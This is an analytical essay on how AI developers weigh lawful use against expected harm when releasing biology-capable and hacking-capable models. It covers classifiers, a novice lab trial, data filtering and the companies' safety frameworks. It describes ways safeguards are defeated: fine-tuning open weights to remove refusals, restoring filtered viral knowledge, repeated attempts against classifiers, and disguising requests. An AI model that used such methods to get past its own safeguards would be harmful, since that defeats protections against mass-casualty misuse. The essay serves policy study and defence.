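Anthropic responded by sending most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Nearly all of those requests must have been lawful. Patients trying to understand a blood test and students revising for an exam got the weaker model. *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, in the trade publication pharmaphorum, reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions on several subjects.

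Anthropic's results give some idea of what biologists were missing. Its protein designers estimated that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of their work about tenfold. In one study, the model found strong drug-design candidates for nine of 14 proteins. Outside scientists could not use the public version for such work. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented further results from a combination of Mythos and Opus models but acknowledged that life science research was "currently blocked in our most capable model".

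How much biologists lost depends on what Anthropic would have done otherwise. Anthropic wrote that developing better safeguards first would have delayed Fable by weeks or months for everybody. Biologists could not have used the model for biology during that delay either, and after the launch they could at least use it for programming or writing. They therefore lost little compared with a delay, but a great deal compared with an unrestricted release.

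### What Anthropic later allowed

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced a more precise classifier. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmless and dangerous content, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model than before.

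Most of the benefit went to people with everyday health questions, students, and doctors and nurses doing clinical work. Fable still handed off requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which Anthropic regards as dual-use. The company said that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The 85% figure could therefore be correct even if a vaccine researcher noticed no difference.

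Anthropic gave two examples of why it could not allow everything with a medical purpose. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure drop sharply. In both cases, an observer would see work on a dangerous substance and would have to trust the scientists about its purpose.

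People can exploit this. In September, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, reported that Anthropic had found requests reaching Claude through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with links to civilian and military institutions. Some of the researchers had disguised the purpose of their work. One reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal to modify a virus. The lawful-use test, applied to each request separately, would probably have allowed most of what they asked, since a single request can look legitimate even when the project is dangerous.

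*Behold Mythos!*, a review of the June release in the newsletter The Batch, argued that people should be able to use a product "as they wish for any legitimate purpose". It objected to limits on using Fable to build competing AI models, but described the split between a public and a restricted version as reasonable for security. The principle is attractive as a general rule, but a company can follow it only if it can tell which purposes are legitimate. In virology, that usually requires knowing who is asking and what else they are doing.

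Both Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore turned to vetted access for life scientists, as they did for security teams. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and offers less restricted models to selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI. The company sensibly reviews each applicant's biosafety and security controls, but a small laboratory without a service agreement can't use the programme, however harmless its research.

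The weaker model, Opus 5, took over from Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic treats it as having reached CB-1 too, and the older, narrower classifiers still block its answers to questions about weapons. Sending a virologist's request to Opus 5 therefore limits how much expert help she gets, but Anthropic still relies on a classifier to keep novices from making a known weapon.

Classifiers also do not protect against theft. Anthropic thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unrestricted biology skills, for instance by stealing the weights. It did not think any state was making this a priority. But states are the actors most able to turn expert help into a weapon, and US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes.

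On 1 September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had also reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biology safeguards for the matching public version. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that the judgement rested largely on subjective evidence. It also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although it had let outsiders examine other risks. The critique asked Anthropic to give the model more computing time in tests, because a model with too little may seem less capable than it is. These requests are reasonable, and an independent opinion is especially useful when a company is unsure whether its model has reached a threshold the company set.

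### The trial of 153 novices

Most tests of biological risk involve putting questions to models or having experts rate the models' answers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead measured what people could do in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off.

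From June to August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus of the kind that carries gene therapies. The participants' only training was in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models. The assessors did not know which group had produced the results.

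The main question was how many participants would complete the three core tasks. Very few did in either group.

| Result | AI models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded in growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded in growing cells, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, though the difference was statistically significant only among the regular attenders. It also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would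 mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The participants' opinions are consistent with a modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI models came to see them as less helpful, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. The models often got details wrong in the DNA assembly task, and a beginner was unlikely to notice.

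The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices with biology. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and putting the separate steps together, which probably made the work easier for both groups than a real project would have been.

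The larger limitation is that the participants used models from mid-2025, while Anthropic's concern in 2026 was about models that can outperform experts on some complex tasks. The trial also tested beginners, so it provides evidence about CB-1 but very little about CB-2. A model that beginners can't use well might be valuable to a virologist, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

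### Leaving knowledge out of open models

Fable's safeguards began too broad, and Anthropic narrowed them two months later. It could have tightened them just as easily if it had found them too weak. A developer can't make either correction after publishing a model's weights, and anyone with the files can train the model to stop refusing. If the developer wants the model to be bad at something, it has to ensure that before publication, in a way that is hard to reverse.

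Developers can leave material out of a model's training data. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute and its partners published in February 2025, learned to predict the next letter of a genome by training on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, much as a text model learns to predict the next word. Researchers can use it, for example, to estimate whether a mutation is likely to cause disease. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria.

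The exclusion had the intended effect at first. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues reported in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2025) that the model was poor at predicting the excluded viruses' genomes, and did little better than chance at predicting how mutations affect the proteins of viruses that infect people. The model remained useful for the rest of biology.

Later studies showed that excluding certain viruses from the training data was a safeguard that could easily be weakened. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that further training could quickly restore some of the missing ability, and that the original model already contained traces of useful information about the excluded viruses. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and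 it improved even on viruses that were not in the new data. It could then identify some variants that evade the immune system, but it scored only 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither study showed that the altered model could design a working pathogen.

Excluding data has worked better for language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some, they first removed documents that might teach dangerous biology. They used a list of suspicious terms to flag documents, then a classifier to check some of those more closely. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

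The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further on relevant text. The models resisted up to 10,000 rounds of this training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), roughly the length of 2,500 books. Earlier methods, which altered a model after its main training, had achieved less than a tenth as much resistance. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for instance through a search tool. Filtering therefore protects best against people who neither have the information nor know where to find it.

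It isn't clear why excluding data worked better in *Deep Ignorance* than in Evo 2. Perhaps viral genomes have enough in common with other genomes that a DNA model needs little new data to learn them, whereas a language model has to learn a technical subject almost from scratch. The studies also measured different things. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by 2026 standards, and a larger one might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining data.

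### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own models

In August 2025, OpenAI published two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b (about 117 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b (about 21 billion). It had filtered some hazardous material about biology and chemistry from their training data. Before publishing the models, it also tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make them.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained the larger model to stop refusing, then to perform as well as possible on tasks related to biological threats, using a web browser. They also trained a version for hacking. This is a much better test of an open model than checking that the original refuses dangerous requests, because a criminal could remove the refusals.

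Even after this training, the model did worse in both fields than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" level of danger. The altered version was at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models in biology. OpenAI based its conclusion that it could publish the weights on marginal risk, not on whether the models had lawful uses.

The trial of 153 novices offers some indirect support, because o3 was among the models that the AI group could use. If o3 did not help beginners much, a weaker model probably wouldn't either. But the participants did not have a version trained for the purpose, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Comparing the altered gpt-oss model with o3 was also less reassuring than it might seem, because o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model. A month before the release, OpenAI had begun treating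 a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" for biology as a precaution.

OpenAI's result also depends on what people could do with the model in August 2025. Somebody may later find a better training method or connect the same weights to new laboratory software. By then it is too late to withdraw the files, so a company needs some margin for improvements it can't foresee. It can't determine how much margin it needs by testing the model on the day of release.

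### Could the lawful-use test justify removing vaccine data?

The virus genomes that Evo 2's developers left out of its training data are very useful in medicine. Scientists began designing COVID-19 vaccines within days of Chinese researchers publishing the virus's genome in January 2020. A model that could predict how a virus will mutate might help scientists update a vaccine before a new variant spreads. Roughly the same prediction could also help someone look for a variant that the vaccine doesn't stop.

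These data pass the lawful-use test on all three readings. Lawful uses are easy to imagine, laboratories use the data every day, and scientists collected them mainly to understand and prevent disease. If a lawful use were reason enough to include the data, the developers should have kept them in. Supporters of the removal therefore need a different justification, such as the size of the possible harm and the fact that the weights can't be recalled.

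Applying the main-purpose test to individual documents would still leave some dangerous material in a model's training data. The test would exclude a document written to teach people how to make a weapon, with almost no loss to vaccine research. But it would keep ordinary papers about how viruses spread or escape immunity, and a model can learn dangerous biology from those too. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* was more protective because it did not depend on whether each document was written for a good purpose.

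The treaties' wording works better because it requires a peaceful purpose to justify the particular type and quantity. A vaccine laboratory can therefore justify something that the general public can't. For AI, this might mean publishing a model trained without the viral data and giving vetted laboratories access to a hosted model trained with it. Similarly, the treaties let a laboratory have the Schedule 1 chemicals its research requires without entitling everyone else to them.

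Some honest scientists would still be worse off. A public laboratory may need to run a model on its own computers to protect patients' records, or may be in a country whose institutions an American company is reluctant to approve. Such laboratories gain the most from open weights, and one of them could be the first to see a new outbreak. A two-week wait for approval would matter more to a laboratory during an epidemic than to a security firm that wants to test a client's network.

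The laboratory might restore the missing ability itself, because the genomes are still in public databases. An attacker could do the same, and the easier the ability is to restore, the less protection removing the data gives. Skilled teams will restore it more easily than beginners, so removing the data may protect mainly against people with little training, who gained only modestly from AI in the laboratory trial. The value of that protection depends largely on how much more a beginner could do with a model from late 2026 than with one from mid-2025.

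## Lawful use compared with expected harm

Anthropic and OpenAI worried about how much harm a misuse could do and how much their models added to existing tools, so they restricted capabilities that plainly had lawful uses. The lawful-use test includes neither factor. A simple formula shows how much difference leaving them out can make.

### A simple model of a release

Suppose people use a released capability N times. A share m of those uses is malicious and the rest are lawful. Each lawful use brings a benefit b, and each misuse that succeeds does harm h. The model raises the chance that a misuse succeeds by u, compared with the other tools the person could have used. If a fraudster would succeed 10% of the time with other tools and 12% of the time with the model, u is two percentage points. Then:

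Net value of the release = N[(1 − m)b − m·u·h]

The comparison is between the benefit to lawful users and the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by the added chance of it.

On its most lenient reading, the lawful-use test depends only on whether m is below 1. When m equals 1, release has no benefit, so refusing is right unless u is zero, in which case release changes nothing. When m is below 1, the net value is positive only if m is less than b/(b + u·h). The lenient reading in effect sets that limit at 1, which is correct only if a malicious use does no expected harm.

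The substantial-use reading sets the same lower limit, perhaps a half, for a cassette recorder and a virus. A half would be right only if u·h equaled b. The main-purpose test doesn't use m.

The figures in these three illustrations are invented:

| Illustration | N | m | b | u | h | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mostly unlawful, minor harm:** a tool that removes watermarks from photographs | 1 million | 80% | £2 | 20% | £1 | +£240,000 |
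| **Mixed use, serious harm:** a tool that breaks into company networks | 10,000 | 30% | £100 | 1% | £50,000 | −£800,000 |
| **Almost all lawful, catastrophic harm:** a general-purpose model that can help with a biological weapon | 100 million | 1 in 10 million | £1 | 0.1% | £1 trillion | About −£9.9 billion |

All three have lawful uses. Only the watermark tool is worth releasing, although it looks worst if one counts users, because most of them are taking photographs they haven't paid for. The result for the network tool depends heavily on what else intruders can get. If a similar free tool appeared and u fell from 1% to 0.4%, releasing the network tool would do £100,000 more good than harm.

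In the third illustration, only ten of the 100 million uses are malicious, and together they have about a 1% chance of causing the catastrophe. If the developer released the model, nothing would probably go wrong, and the decision would look better than it was.

The formula is crude because it assigns a value to lives, weighs one person's gain against another's loss, and treats each misuse as a separate event. Also, b, like u, should count only what the model adds. A student who could get the same help from another model gains very little from this one, so a developer that counts the whole benefit but only the added harm will overestimate the value of releasing its model.

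### Adding a classifier

A developer that hosts its model can also use a classifier. Suppose the classifier stops a share c of malicious requests (its catch rate) and a share f of lawful ones (its false-alarm rate). The formula becomes:

Net value = N[(1 − m)(1 − f)b − m(1 − c)·u·h]

If 0.1% of 1,000,000 requests are malicious, a classifier with c at 95% and f at 5% stops 950 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 49,950 of the 999,000 lawful ones. Fewer than 2% of the 50,900 requests it flags are malicious, because lawful requests are so much more common that even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

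The classifier stops about 53 lawful requests for every malicious one, so it is worth using if the expected harm from a malicious request, u·h, is more than about 53 times the benefit of a lawful one, b. For requests to the watermark tool, u·h would be 20p and b would be £2, so the classifier would do more harm than good. For requests for help with the biological weapon, u·h would be £1 billion, and the harm prevented would far outweigh the benefits lost to false alarms.

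Real classifiers can do much better than a 5% false-alarm rate, at least on narrow subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system to stop people from using Claude to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Its developers chose the settings that caught the most attacks while keeping false alarms below 0.5% or 5%, depending on the test.

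Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the rate to 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier instead of refusing them itself. In the example above, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% would mean about 500 false alarms, and nearly two thirds of the flagged requests would be malicious. Such a low rate would be harder to achieve for hacking requests.

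The catch rate is less dependable, since an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, someone who made 14 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer closed the account first. Cunningham and colleagues had people attack their final system for more than 1,700 hours. Nobody found a single method that got it to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model, although experts had managed this against an intermediate version.

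Evading a classifier can also make the model less useful to the attacker, which lowers u. When the researchers disguised questions from a difficult science test using two methods that attackers use, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one method and to 32% with the other.

### Marginal risk

Because u counts only what the model adds, the formula measures marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a framework for assessing this risk when a developer publishes a model's weights (*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, 2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) traces the idea to an earlier policy brief, which recommended comparing open models with closed ones or with older technology.

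The framework has six steps. For a model that could write fraudulent emails, they would be roughly as follows:

1. Specify the threat, including who would send the emails and how they would get the money.
2. Find out how much of this fraud already happens without open models.
3. Consider existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on payments.
4. Look for evidence that emails written with the model would deceive more people.
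5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the additional fraud.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A persuasive email does little extra harm if the bank stops the payment anyway. A test in which people just rate the model's emails would not measure this, because it covers only part of the fourth step.

Kapoor and colleagues examined studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They thought researchers disagreed so much partly because they had analysed different steps and made different assumptions. The evidence has since improved in some areas, but Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

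The result also depends on which tools are used for comparison. Suppose five developers release models one after another, and each release raises a criminal's chance of success by another percentage point. Each developer can truthfully say that it added only one point, but the fifth model adds five points compared with the tools available before the first release. The one-point figure is the right one for a developer that wants to know what its own release will change, while the five-point figure is more useful to a government that could restrain all five developers.

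### How three developers decide

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July comes closest to the formula. Anthropic promises to publish regular risk reports explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. The policy allows it to argue that its models add little to the risk from other companies' AI. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive can't approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, trustees who help oversee the company. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' AI.

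OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not already cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with tools such as those available in 2021. When a model reaches the "High" level of danger, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also requires such safeguards during development. The company's advisers consider the model's abilities, the possible harm, the safeguards and what other developers have released, but the framework doesn't list benefits to users among these factors.

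If another developer releases a comparable model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first conclude that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which should slow a race to the bottom.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists factors that correspond closely to the formula, including the scale of the release (N), how often people have tried to misuse similar models (m), what other public models can do (u), how serious past incidents were (h) and how well the safeguards work (c). But the company decides whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" without multiplying these factors together, and admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

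| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for going ahead | Benefits justify the risks | Safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| Fixed point of comparison | AI models of 2023, for new chemical and biological weapons | Tools of 2021 | Tools without generative AI |
| Other developers' models | Can support a decision to go ahead | Can justify weaker safeguards, on conditions | Can lower the estimated risk |
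| Must the capability have a lawful use? | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked |

None of the three companies makes release depend on lawful use, because they all assume that lawful uses exist. OpenAI, for instance, says that biological capability can lead to cures as well as weapons. If a lawful use were enough for release, the company would have no reason to set danger levels for that capability.

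OpenAI applied its framework to Astra in September 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen the safeguards. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced a broad release. The company initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, and warned that its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

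In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra was also much more capable at hacking. If each successful request were five times as useful to an attacker as before, the expected harm would be slightly higher than with the old model. A developer therefore can't judge a release from its safeguards alone. The refusal rate doesn't show that releasing Astra was a mistake, because OpenAI also had other safeguards, including classifiers and monitoring.

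The framework is about to change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach covering both training and release.

### A rule or a calculation?

The best argument for the lawful-use test is that people can apply it without predicting anything. A small company with no safety team could use it, and its customers would know what to expect. The test also gives less discretion to companies that make money from a release or might gain by keeping a capability from competitors. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the company's policy, criticises the policy for still relying on internal judgement "with limited external accountability".

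A calculation can leave a company a lot of discretion. In the biological illustration, the release has a net value of about −£9.9 billion if u is one in 1,000 and about +£90 million if u is one in a million. A company that wanted to release the model could assume one in a million, and it would be very hard to prove it wrong. The laboratory trial of 153 novices could not even establish whether AI made them more likely to succeed at a typical task. The other quantities are not much better known, because malicious users hide their intentions and nobody has a record of past AI-assisted pandemics from which to estimate h.

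But not knowing these quantities doesn't make the lawful-use test right. A developer that releases everything with a lawful use acts as though u·h were negligible, which is also an estimate, and a reckless one for a biological weapon. The test is also less predictable than it seems. Ministers were wrong for years about whether radar detectors had a lawful use, and people can read "lawful use" in at least three ways. Only one of these readings requires no facts about users, and it allows almost everything.

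Uncertainty matters much more when the possible harm is large. In the watermark example, suppose the developer has badly underestimated u, and every unlawful use succeeds only because of the tool. The release would then lose £400,000, so a simple rule that sometimes gets such cases wrong may cost less than studying each one. In the biological example, suppose the developer is 90% confident that u is one in a million but gives a 10% chance to its being one in 1,000. The average is about one in 10,000, which makes the expected harm about £1 billion, or ten times the benefit, even though the developer is probably right that the model adds almost no danger.

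This reasoning can also go too far, because even a tiny probability of a large enough imagined disaster can make any release look unacceptable. OpenAI guards against this by tracking only dangers that are plausible and measurable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework therefore applies only to specific, named risks. The requirement probably excludes many imaginary dangers, but also some real ones that nobody can measure yet.

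When m, u and h are poorly known, the case for a release the developer can reverse, such as hosted access for a limited group, is stronger than the case for the lawful-use test. The formula treats a release as a single decision, so it leaves out the value of what the developer would learn from a reversible release and makes publishing the weights look better than it is.

A developer can also use a calculation to write a rule in advance. For example, it might decide not to release a model that gives beginners substantial help with a biological weapon unless outsiders have tested the safeguards. The estimate behind the rule would still be rough, but the developer would make it before it had a launch date to meet, and its promise would be public.

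Anthropic's original policy worked somewhat like this. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it replaced that policy with one that relies more on case-by-case arguments. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

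Both reasons have some force. Safeguards improve quickly, so a list written two years ahead may require the wrong ones. But any developer could use the argument about competitors to justify going ahead, and the new policy gives Anthropic more discretion at a time when its models are becoming more dangerous. The obvious remedy is for outsiders to check the company's estimates. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside reviews of its risk reports. So far it has committed to a full review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and omits important information from the public version. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but Anthropic doesn't have to publish that one.
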